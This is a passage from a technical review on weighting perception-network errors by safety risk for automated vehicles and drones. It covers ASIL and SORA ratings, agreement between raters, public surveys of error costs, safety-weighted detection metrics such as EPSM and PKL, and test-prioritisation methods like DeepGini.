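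The same misclassification type gets the lowest level in town and the highest on a motorway. The level also depends on who is in the car. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 once the car no longer relies on a driver, since the occupants may be blind or have no licence. For a driverless car in a city, most dangers to pedestrians would then get E4 and C3, so the level would depend on severity alone. People outside the car can still affect controllability, and the third row stays at C2 because of the driver behind.

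None of the three grades reflects how often the network is wrong, so a tester has to measure the error rate separately, as in the Japanese table.

An error's tier can depend on how engineers read the exposure scale. Krisper notes that they can read exposure either as how often a situation occurs or as its share of total operating time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once a month, and each encounter lasts three seconds. That is E3 by frequency, but three seconds a month is far below 1% of driving time, so it is E2 at most by duration. With S3 and C3, the first reading gives ASIL C and the second gives at most ASIL B. Teams need to choose one reading before they start, or they could put the same encounter in different tiers even when they agree on the facts.

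An ASIL determines which safety requirements and measures a developer must apply, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes. It does not measure expected harm. The letters can sort errors into tiers but, like plus signs, they don't provide weights for a risk score.

### Aircraft software and drone flights

Aviation assigns software a level, which the standard DO-178C calls a design assurance level, based on the worst failure the software could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives for planning, review and testing, while Level D software must meet 26. The levels do not grade exposure. A separate target limits the probability of failure, to roughly one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure of a large airliner.

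A delivery drone with a failing battery may use a neural network to find an empty place to land. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives emergency landing as a task that needs a neural network, because no other method can pick out pedestrians in the camera image. If the network classifies two people on a lawn as grass, the drone may land on them. Guidance for drones has generally treated a likely death on the ground as catastrophic, which points to Level A. If the network instead mistakes a shrub for a person, the drone flies on to the next lawn, and the error is minor (Level D) as long as the battery lasts.

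Both errors come from the same network, and a design assurance level applies to a piece of software, so the whole network must meet Level A unless something else in the drone guards against the worse error. The level therefore doesn't distinguish between the errors, but a tester can still apply the underlying severity classes, from catastrophic to minor, to each type of misclassification.

Drone operators also rate planned flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. The air risk class, from a to d, reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine a level from I to VI, which sets how strict the safety requirements are.

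Under version 2.5, from 2024, a flight over a suburb with a few thousand people per square kilometre starts in ground risk class 6 if the drone is up to 3 metres across and flies at up to 35 metres per second. Low flight over a town is usually in air risk class c, which gives level V. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the same drone starts in ground risk class 4 and is usually in air risk class b, which gives level III. An accepted parachute can lower the ground risk class by one, which would reduce the suburban flight to level IV.

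SORA assigns one level to the whole flight, so missing the people on the lawn and mistaking a shrub for a person get the same level. The network's accuracy matters in SORA only if the operator relies on the network to reduce the risk, and the operator must then show how well it works. A tester can still use SORA to decide how much weight to give a missed person in a flight over a suburb compared with one over a field. Ranking types of misclassification against each other requires a hazard analysis like the Japanese one.

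### A class, a pair of classes or a scene

The simplest scheme assigns each true class to a risk tier, so that every error on a pedestrian, for example, counts as high-risk. This needs no labels beyond those already in the test suite, and regulators and road users can discuss the tiers. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives object categories from legal, safety and perception needs, and suggests that accident statistics could later be used to quantify the likelihood and severity of collisions. But a scheme based only on the true class treats mistaking a pedestrian for a rider as no less risky than mistaking a pedestrian for empty road.

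Assigning tiers to pairs of classes fixes this, but the list of pairs is long. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has 19 classes in its standard tests, which makes 19 × 18 = 342 misclassification types. Raters must either merge classes or choose a few pairs, as the Japanese group did with its 12. Salay and colleagues developed a more systematic method, described by Ferreira and colleagues, that rates the severity of what the vehicle would do after each of a classifier's possible errors.

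Pairs still don't account for the scene in which an error occurs. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, counts only hazardous errors, and whether a missed object is hazardous can depend on how far away it is. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies a stricter test, under which an error is relevant to safety only if it changes the planner's safety decision, for example by causing needless emergency braking. A phantom vehicle in the next lane may not meet that test.

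It seems best to assign a risk tier to each pair of classes in a particular scene, because the pair and the scene together determine the hazard. The rows on the Japanese posters have this form. But the benchmark's score gives one level to each misclassification type, so misclassifying a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement counts as much as misclassifying one in front of the bumper. The cropped images that Ishikawa and Arcaini describe couldn't support finer tiers, since a picture of a rider doesn't show whether a lorry is close behind the car. Assigning tiers by scene requires recorded distances, speeds and surrounding traffic. With those, a tester can also compute criticality from motion instead of asking people to judge it. But finer tiers hold fewer test inputs each, and a tier of 200 images was already too small to show much.

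### Whether two raters agree

*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 has no truly objective rating method and relies on experts' skill and mental models. Ratings vary between experts, and the same expert may rate the same event differently on another day.

Few figures show how much experts' risk grades vary in driving. For the benchmark *SAFARI*, two safety engineers independently reviewed each hazard, including its grades for severity, exposure and controllability, and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before settling their differences. This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured agreement. Both engineers had first calibrated on examples of borderline cases, and they were reviewing analyses that certified engineers had already produced in workshops. People who see an existing answer tend to stay near it, so two teams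 working without an existing analysis would probably agree less.

Computer security uses similar scales and has somewhat better measurements of how well assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security measures from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.58 with disagreements weighted in proportion to their size and 0.73 with large ones weighted more heavily. Most disagreements concerned security measures that the documentation mentioned but nobody could inspect directly.

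Agreement was higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight raters matched the severity bands derived from an earlier rater's scores in 111 of 120 ratings. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned the answers into a band. The two studies rated different things, so they don't prove that narrow questions work better, but the method is easy to copy. Raters of driving errors could estimate the collision speed and the time left to react, and a rule could then assign the tier. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes such a rule for severity, which uses crash statistics to convert the change in speed during a crash into a range of likely injuries.

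If these percentages carried over to the 12 Japanese misclassification types, two teams would place about five types differently at 60% agreement and about one at 90%. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, moving an error by one tier changes its weight tenfold. The tiers can be wrong even when agreement is high, because engineers with the same training can overlook the same risks.

### Asking the public

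Chan and colleagues surveyed the public online between June 2019 and November 2020, and 520 people answered 5,045 questions. Each question showed a Cityscapes street scene with one object marked, such as a person. To keep the task manageable, they merged the 19 Cityscapes classes into six: driveable ground, other ground, static objects, information (such as signs), humans and dynamic objects.

Participants set a slider for each of the five wrong answers to show how bad it would be for the car to confuse the object with that category. Mistaking a car for a bus was the reference point, with a severity of 1. From there the slider rose by factors of ten to a million, labelled "fatal". At the start, the survey randomly assigned each person to answer either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as another road user.

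People outside the car gave mistaking a human for driveable ground an average cost of about 320,000, while passengers gave it 55,000 (both geometric means). Women and men differed more, at about 450,000 and 40,000 respectively. Chan and colleagues shuffled the answers between groups a million times. The overall difference between shuffled groups exceeded the one between passengers and outsiders in only 0.52% of cases, and never exceeded the one between women and men. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it appears to treat answers as independent although each person gave about ten. Both differences were much smaller than the difference between the public's costs and equal costs for all errors.

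The researchers then applied each group's average costs to a trained network that labels every pixel of an image. They kept the network's weights fixed and changed only the rule for choosing each pixel's label. They counted a person as overlooked unless the network labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human. The two distances are the assumed braking distances at 50 and 30 km/h.

| Source of costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
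|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 745 (18.9%) | 90 (11.0%) |
| Passengers | 534 (13.5%) | 77 (9.4%) |
| Road users outside the car | 607 (15.4%) | 82 (10.0%) |
| Women | 599 (15.2%) | 81 (9.9%) |
| Men | 550 (13.9%) | 79 (9.7%) |

With each group's costs, the network overlooked fewer people than with equal costs. Within the shorter distance, where a miss leaves the least time to react, the largest reduction was only 13 people out of 817. But with the passengers' costs, precision for humans fell from 88.2% to 85.0%, and average precision over all classes fell from 94.0% to 85.9%.

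The groups that set the highest penalty for missing a human overlooked more people than the other groups did. Chan and colleagues explain that these groups also set higher penalties for the opposite error, seeing a human where there is none, and only the ratio between the penalties affects the answer. If someone sets a penalty of 100,000 for a miss and 1,000 for a false alarm, the system should answer "human" when the probability of a human is above about 1%. Someone who considers both errors more serious and sets penalties of 300,000 and 10,000 raises that threshold to 3.2%. This makes the system less sensitive to people, which participants almost certainly didn't intend.

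Many participants struggled with the task. On a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated), 412 participants rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 on average. Some wrote that they couldn't put themselves in the place of an AI, or that they only worked out what they thought after several questions. Participants told to imagine being outside the car saw the same pictures as the other participants, taken from inside the car.

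The survey also could not represent the most serious error on the Japanese posters, which was confusing pedestrians with riders. Cityscapes groups both as humans, so if the survey kept that grouping, this error carried no penalty.

### Who is entitled to set the costs

Engineers who keep the default of equal weights for all errors are also making a choice, perhaps without noticing. The National Institute of Informatics expected companies to differ, and planned trials that reflect each company's policies on automated driving and its own driving data. Tailoring the weights to a company is reasonable for facts about where its cars will drive, but harder to defend for the value of a pedestrian's life, because the company's customers sit inside the car and pedestrians never agreed to the risk. In the survey, telling respondents to imagine sitting in the car cut the weight they gave to missing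 a person to about a sixth, which suggests that taking the passenger's side affects the judgement.

Official ethics guidelines leave some room for choice. In 2017, a German government commission prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Chan and colleagues read this as allowing a developer to set penalties for errors in advance, without regard to any particular person. In 2020, a European expert group went further and called for deliberation with the wider public. However, majority opinion may undervalue minorities. For example, none of the survey's six categories separates wheelchair users from other people, so respondents could not ask for extra protection for them.

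It seems best to have engineers use crash statistics to estimate how fast the car will be going, whether the driver behind can stop and what injuries are likely, and to let the public and its regulators decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided injury. They should see the consequences before they answer. Chan and colleagues recommend showing participants which people the car would overlook under the weights they had chosen for each error.

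Teams can address the remaining disagreement by writing a rationale for every tier that states the scene, hazard, assumed speeds and assumed driver, so that a critic can dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole table. Several raters can also work separately before they compare notes, and publish how often they differed. Under ISO 26262, engineers should classify conservatively when in doubt. This is sensible for a single hazard, but applying it to every dispute in a test suite would gradually fill the top tier until it was no longer useful for setting priorities.

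A sensitivity check shows whether a dispute over tiers affects the choice of system. Suppose a second team thought that every high-tier error in the comparison of Systems A and B belonged in the middle tier. With the remaining two tiers weighted 10 and 1, System A's risk score would fall from 2,990 to 1,190 and System B's from 1,344 to 984. System B would still have the lower score, so the two teams could choose it without settling their dispute.

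## Recorded and simulated driving: what safety-weighted measures reveal

Recorded drives contain the distances and speeds that the Japanese benchmark's cropped images lacked. In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used public datasets, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each road user, which gives the road user's position, size and speed from frame to frame. A computer can use these figures to rate how much each object matters to the car, without an expert judging every scene.

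### Rating an object from its motion

Distance is the crudest way to rate an object's importance, since a van 10 metres behind and falling back matters less than a stationary one 40 metres ahead. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is a better measure. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a pedestrian walks into its path 25 metres ahead, the time to collision is 25/13.9, or 1.8 seconds. Testers usually call an object critical when its time to collision is below a threshold of between 1 and 4 seconds.

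This calculation assumes that the car and the object keep their speed, and it gives infinity for a near miss. Reachability analysis instead computes every position that each could reach in the next few seconds, whatever their speed, and checks whether the two regions overlap. Engineers can also compute how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid the object. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews the many variants.

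Any of these ratings can replace plain counting in a test score. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposed a "safety-weighted recall", for which *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) combines distance, colliding paths and time to collision into a weight κ for each object. In its simplest form,

$$R_S=\frac{\sum_{\text{detected}}\kappa}{\sum_{\text{all}}\kappa}$$

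If a pedestrian has a weight of 0.9 and nine parked cars have weights of 0.05 each, a detector that misses only the pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 90% and a weighted recall of 33%.

### The EPSM object score

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply an object's criticality, meaning how necessary it is to perceive it, by the severity of a collision with it. For vehicles, they turn time to collision into a criticality between 0 and 1, and compute a similar value from the time *t* until the closest approach and the distance *d* at that moment:

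$$C_{TTC}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3(TTC-2.5)}},\qquad C_{TTCE}=\max\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{3(t-2.5)}},\ \frac{1}{1+e^{3(d-4.5)}}\right)$$

They repeat the calculation from the viewpoint of the vehicle behind and take the largest value as the object's criticality *c*. Because the second formula takes the larger term, a lorry that will pass 30 metres away in one second gets an oddly high score of 0.99.

Pedestrians can turn at any moment, so they get a criticality of 1 anywhere within a circle around the car. The circle's radius is the distance they walk in four seconds, which is 5.6 metres at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian in the example is well outside the circle, although the car will reach them in under two seconds. The paper gives no separate rule for pedestrians outside the circle. The vehicle formula gives the pedestrian in the example a criticality of 0.89.

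Severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents. For a pedestrian of age *A* and a car at *V* km/h, the probabilities of death ($P_K$) and of death or serious injury ($P_{KSI}$) are

$$P_K=\frac{1}{1+e^{8.0941-0.0012V^2-0.0525A}},\qquad P_{KSI}=\frac{1}{1+e^{2.9893-0.0013V^2-0.0286A}}$$

The paper converts the probabilities of death ($P_K$) and of death or serious injury ($P_{KSI}$) into a severity *I*. Its stepwise mapping simplifies to $I = 0.8P_{KSI}$ when $P_K$ is below 0.5, and $I = 0.6 + 0.4P_K$ otherwise. A 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h has a 5% chance of dying and an 80% chance of death or serious injury, so *I* is 0.64. Missing this pedestrian has a weight of *w* = 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.57.

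The score for the scene puts the worst error first and multiplies it by 16:

$$S_{obj}=1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+\sum_{i\ge2}w_i}{16c_0+4c_1+\sum_{i\ge2}c_i}$$

Suppose the scene contains four other road users, one with a criticality of 0.5 and three with 0.1, and the detector finds them all, so their weights *w* are zero. The score is then 0.45. The paper describes scores of 0.4 to 0.6 as "bad, low probability of minor injuries", which is hard to reconcile with an 80% chance of death or serious injury. If the pedestrian were alone in the scene, the score would be 0.36, one band lower. Detecting harmless objects still raises the score a little, despite the factor of 16.

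An earlier measure from the same group avoids this. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) multiplies a frame's score by 0.5 if an undetected object risks serious injury, and by 0 if it would probably mean a fatal collision, in which case good detections elsewhere can't raise the score.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes. The average F1 score for objects was 0.974, while the average safety score was 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. In one scenario, the detector missed a car coming from the left. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car approached, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. But in most scenarios the two scores agreed. The detector was a statistical model that missed objects at set rates, so the experiment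 shows how the score behaves but doesn't rank real networks.

### Braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues use physical units instead. If *R* is the gap to a missed object, Δ*v* the closing speed, *t* the reaction time (0.3 seconds) and $a_o$ the object's own acceleration, their equations for the braking needed rearrange to

$$a=\frac{(\Delta v-a_o t)^2}{2\left(R-\Delta v\,t+\tfrac12 a_o t^2\right)}-a_o$$

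The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest required deceleration during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². For the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, who isn't moving along the road, the formula gives 13.9²/(2 × 20.8) = 4.6 m/s², which is above the 4 m/s² that the researchers call critical. If the detector misses the pedestrian for another half second, the required deceleration rises to 6.9 m/s², and half a second later it exceeds the cap.

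The False Speed Reduction (FSR) measures the effect of a phantom, an object that isn't there. It is the average braking demand, calculated from the same formula with $a_o=0$, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. A phantom pedestrian in the same place for half a second would reduce speed by 4.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 metres per second, just under the paper's critical level of 2.5.

Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) covers steering. If *d* is the sideways offset that the two would have without steering, *w* the offset needed to pass safely and *T* the time left after reacting,

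$$\text{LEA}=\frac{2\,(w-|d|)}{T^2}\quad\text{for } |d|<w$$

and it is zero otherwise. The safe offset *w* is half the combined width of car and object plus half a metre. Steering and braking can give very different answers. In one recorded scene, a network missed the car ahead for 38 frames. MDR reached the cap, but LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², a gentle lane change, provided that the next lane was free.

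None of these formulas includes injury. A parked lorry 25 metres ahead requires the same braking as the pedestrian and gets the same MDR, whereas EPSM would distinguish them.

### Whether detectors change places

A new score matters to a developer mainly if it changes which detector looks best. The largest comparison is by Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, first published in 2022. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 on each of four backbones (image-recognition networks that another team had already trained), and tested them on street scenes from CityPersons.

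The usual benchmark on these images leaves out pedestrians who are small or more than 35% hidden, which can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues sorted the pedestrians into five groups. Three contain people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The other two split the clearly visible pedestrians into a near group of 348 and a far group of 1,269. The dividing line is 22 metres, the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road.

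They also sorted false alarms into wrongly sized boxes around a real person, slightly misplaced boxes, and "ghosts" with no person nearby. A second box around a real pedestrian hardly affects how a car drives, but a ghost may make it brake. The table gives the average miss rate for each backbone, and each rate is itself averaged over nine detector settings, from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. The last column counts only ghosts as false alarms.

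| Backbone | Usual benchmark | Near pedestrians | Near pedestrians, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

BGC-HRNet ranks first in every column, but the other three backbones completely reverse their order between the first column and the last. A developer who couldn't use BGC-HRNet would have picked MDLA on the usual benchmark and FPN-ResNet on the last column. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The 95% interval for FPN-ResNet in the last column runs from 1.2% to 2.5%, and MDLA's starts at 2.5%.

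Feifel and colleagues applied a stricter test, checking whether each detector could find every near pedestrian at its most sensitive setting. Seven of the 44 could not. These included four of the 11 built on FPN-ResNet but none of those built on MDLA, which reverses the order again. The largest miss rate was 0.29%, or one pedestrian in 348, so this is weak evidence for preferring MDLA.

Kaul and colleagues compared three systems for detecting and tracking objects. The table covers cars in nuScenes and counts each missed or falsely detected car once, however many frames the error lasts.

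| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Total speed lost to phantoms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

For misses, ranking the systems by critical errors gives the same order as ranking them by all errors, for both cars and trucks on both datasets. For phantoms, the two orders agree in three of the four combinations of dataset and vehicle type. In the fourth, CenterPoint produces more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they disappear sooner and reduce speed less.

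BEVFusion has the most critical misses and by far the fewest phantoms, so even with weighting, choosing between it and the others requires someone to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed car. The researchers also ran every system at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which means different things for different networks, so other thresholds could change the ranking.

Scores that measure how well a predicted box covers an object can also change how detectors rank. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), which favours a box that, seen from the car, covers the whole object and is no farther away than the object. USC does not penalise a box for being too big or too close, because the car would only stop early. It multiplies the share of the object that the box covers by a ratio of true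 to predicted distances, capped at 1. The paper averages this score over objects and classes, then averages the result with the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

On nuScenes, the detectors PGD and BEVFusion scored well on the standard measures but less well on box coverage. After the researchers fine-tuned PGD and another detector, PETR, with a loss that emphasises the side of an object nearest the car, PGD had a lower mean average precision than PETR (47.3% against 53.3%) but a slightly higher combined safety score (65.3% against 64.7%).

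### Disagreement over which objects matter

These rankings all depend on how the researchers define a critical object. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tests several definitions on 5.46 million labelled objects in 161,744 frames from DeepAccident. No standard definition exists, so the researchers produced the labels by rule. One rule marks an object as critical if three existing measures, including time to collision, all flag it. The other marks every object that could reach the car's actual future path, assuming that a pedestrian could walk in any direction.

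Judged against these labels, a time to collision under three seconds was almost always right when it flagged a pedestrian as critical (99% precision), but it flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians (3% recall). Time to accident, a related measure, had 97% recall but only 9% precision, because it flagged nearly every pedestrian. The best existing measure for pedestrians was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, with 61% precision and 28% recall. A new measure by Gamerdinger and colleagues, which allows for sudden turns, reached 96% precision and 45% recall.

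The 3% result is less serious than it looks, because time to collision would have found every critical object under the first labelling rule. The low figure must therefore come mostly from the second rule, which is deliberately cautious. The choice of rule still matters a great deal for risk tiers, since a tester who defined the high tier by time to collision would leave out nearly all the pedestrians that the path rule puts there.

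The same researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from an object's class, position, size and motion. The best, a random forest, reached an F1 score of 0.936 over all road users. It had learned to reproduce the labelling rules, so it can label new data quickly, but its score doesn't show that the rules pick out the objects most likely to cause harm. They also chose each classifier's decision threshold on the test set, which inflates the result.

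Kaul and colleagues found a similar disagreement between their own measures and the older ones. Among missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above four seconds. This is partly because their overlap test ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the critically missed cars on nuScenes were off the recording car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. When they used a stricter test in which each vehicle follows a single predicted path, critical misses across all three systems fell from 2,946 to 47. The stricter test can exclude collisions that a sudden turn would cause, so the true number of dangerous misses could be anywhere between those two figures.

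Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* that a car should avoid hitting anything and that no class, including pedestrians, should count for more than another. Equal weighting makes sense for a measure of whether a crash can happen, but a measure of harm has to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car.

### Scoring perception by the planner's reaction

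Another way to find the errors that matter is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known score of this kind, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It uses a network trained to imitate human driving, which assigns a probability to each place *x* where the car might be at each of the next few moments *t*. With *p* for the true objects and *q* for the detected ones,

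$$\text{PKL}=\sum_t\sum_x p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Missing a car ahead changes the probabilities much more than missing one in a side street. When people were asked which errors were worse, they agreed with PKL significantly more often than with the standard scores. According to Hoss and colleagues, ranking the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge by PKL would have changed their order significantly.

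PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much worse it becomes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a traffic cone that may or may not be in the car's way. Braking is the right choice because a collision would be serious. A detector that wrongly places the cone directly in the path makes the planner more certain of the right action, yet the error can only worsen the detector's PKL score.

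Salay and colleagues addressed this with "incurred severity", which Hoss and colleagues describe as the worst-case severity of the planner's action minus that of the action it would have taken with correct perception. Suppose a planner passes cyclists at 40 km/h and pedestrians at 20 km/h. The injury model in EPSM gives a 40-year-old pedestrian a 56% chance of death or serious injury if hit at 40 km/h and a 21% chance at 20 km/h. Mistaking the pedestrian for a cyclist therefore has an incurred severity of 35 percentage points. The same mistake has an incurred severity of zero if the planner passes both at 20 km/h. The calculation requires the planner's rules, which the supplier of a camera system may not have, and a tester would have to repeat it whenever those rules changed.

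The effect of a missed object also depends on the planner's current action. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects into a scene to find the places where an unseen one would change what the car does. They use the results to decide which parts of an image to examine at high resolution. In about 98% of frames from three sets of recorded drives, this gave the same braking action as examining the whole image, with about a quarter of the pixels. But once the car is braking as hard as it can, no further object changes its action. A test score based only on such changes would give no weight to a pedestrian missed at that moment, even if the car released the brakes a second later.

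### Whether the weighted scores predict collisions

To find out whether scores computed from logs predict collisions, researchers have to test detectors as part of a working driving system. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They compared the number of collisions with scores computed from the logs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports a similar closed-loop test from 2024 by the same team. The figures are correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship between score and collisions and 0 means no linear relationship.

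| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.955 | |
| nuScenes Detection Score with box coverage | | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 | |

In both studies, the score that accounts for safety predicts collisions best. The gain is large in the 2024 test, where average precision explains about half of the variation in collision rates and the combined safety score explains about 86%. The gain is small in the 2023 test because average precision already did well. That test had only 16 detectors, so the 95% interval around average precision's correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the weighted version's 0.955. Eight of the 16 were half-trained copies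 of the other eight, and such a wide range of quality makes it easier for any sensible score to predict collisions than it would be among a few well-trained candidates.

The planner-based scores did worst, which is surprising for measures designed around driving. However, Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or incurred severity. They used a single planner and averaged the distance between two planned paths over every frame of a route, so many small, harmless deviations could outweigh one dangerous moment. Their result is a good reason not to rely on path changes alone, but it is weak evidence about scores that measure how dangerous a change is.

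Giving near objects more weight weakened the correlation with CARLA's overall driving score, because the weighting favours detectors that make the car drive defensively, while the score also rewards finishing the route. In the extreme case, a detector that always reported an obstacle just in front of the bumper would keep the car from ever moving, yet it would satisfy the box-coverage rule perfectly, as Liao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022.

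False alarms can also cause crashes, but the weighted scores capture this poorly. EPSM's object score has no term for false alarms, so a tester has to report precision alongside it. FSR counts them, but it measures lost speed without accounting for traffic behind the car. A false alarm on an empty road therefore gets the same FSR as one that occurs while a lorry is tailgating the car, although in the Japanese risk table the hazard comes entirely from the vehicle behind.

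*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, identifies a further limit of recorded drives. A replay fixes the car's progress in advance, so it cannot show a system trading progress for safety. The same limit applies to the most striking result in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, a cut of nearly 30% in the collision rate, from 0.111% to 0.078%, after training with a safety-weighted loss. These rates come from recorded nuScenes drives, in which other road users could not react to the car's new path.

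Closed-loop simulation shows how the timing of detections affects driving, which a replay does not. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo, an open-source driving system, hit obstacles in eight simulated cases. In one, it detected a pedestrian on and off, and reliably only from about half a second before the impact, so it braked too late. Frame-by-frame recall would have counted each of the earlier detections as a success.

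Simulators have to imitate sensors as well as traffic. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world perception tests essential because the interactions between sensor hardware and its surroundings are hard to reproduce. Schreier and colleagues also gave their simulated car the true lane positions and traffic-light states, so their collision count could not include crashes caused by missing a worn lane marking or a red light hidden by sun glare.

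## Controlled experiments with methods that ignore consequences

Testers can count consequences such as collisions in simulated drives, but most controlled experiments on testing and repairing neural networks use image classifiers and count wrong answers. Some study ordering methods, which prioritise unlabelled images for people to label, and others study repair methods.

### Labelling likely failures first

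A test car records far more images than anyone can afford to label, and an unlabelled image can't show whether the network was right. Ordering methods put the images that the network probably got wrong at the front of the queue. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed an early one that needs only the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to each class:

$$\xi(x)=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

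ξ is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to an image's class probabilities would differ. An image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64, and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.34, so the image with the less certain prediction goes first.

Researchers usually judge an order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For *n* images with *k* errors, where the *i*-th error is at position $o_i$ in the queue,

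$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

Feng and colleagues rescaled this measure so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst 0. On 10,000 handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984. The rival methods, which prioritise images that activate new or unusual parts of the network, scored 0.658 at most. For one of them, 22 images activated everything that the whole set could activate, which left the method little basis for ordering the rest.

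Ordering also works for networks that output numbers instead of classes. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The researchers ran each network up to 100 times with random parts switched off, and ranked the images by how much the answers varied. The ranking achieved 75% to 86% of the score of a perfect order. An answer counted as wrong if its average deviation exceeded 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, so an estimate just past that limit counted the same as one that would steer the aircraft off the runway.

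Newer methods find errors faster. *MetaSel* (2025) uses the relationship between a fine-tuned network and the original to estimate how likely the fine-tuned one is to misclassify each image. Across 68 test settings, it found more misclassified images than ten rival methods with the same labelling budget. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares DuFP with 22 other methods in 18 settings. DuFP had the best APFD in 14 and the second best in the other four. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) questions the assumption that wrong answers come with low confidence. Its method compares versions of the network saved at different points in training and prioritises the images on which their answers vary. All three studies still judge methods by whether they find many errors early.

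That measure does not depend on which errors come early. Suppose a queue of ten images contains two errors, a missed pedestrian and a misclassified balloon, at positions 1 and 6. APFD before rescaling is 0.70 whichever error comes first. If each error's position were weighted by severity, with 100 for the pedestrian and 1 for the balloon, the score would be 0.95 with the pedestrian first and 0.45 with the balloon first.

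DeepGini's ordering also ignores consequences. Suppose a network gives one image 50% for bird and 50% for balloon, so DeepGini scores it 0.5. A second image shows a pedestrian, and the network gives it 90% for pedestrian and 10% for empty road, so DeepGini scores it 0.18 and ranks it below the first. But if a mistake has a severity of 1 for the first image and 100 for the second, and the percentages match how often the network is wrong, the expected harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first image and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the second.

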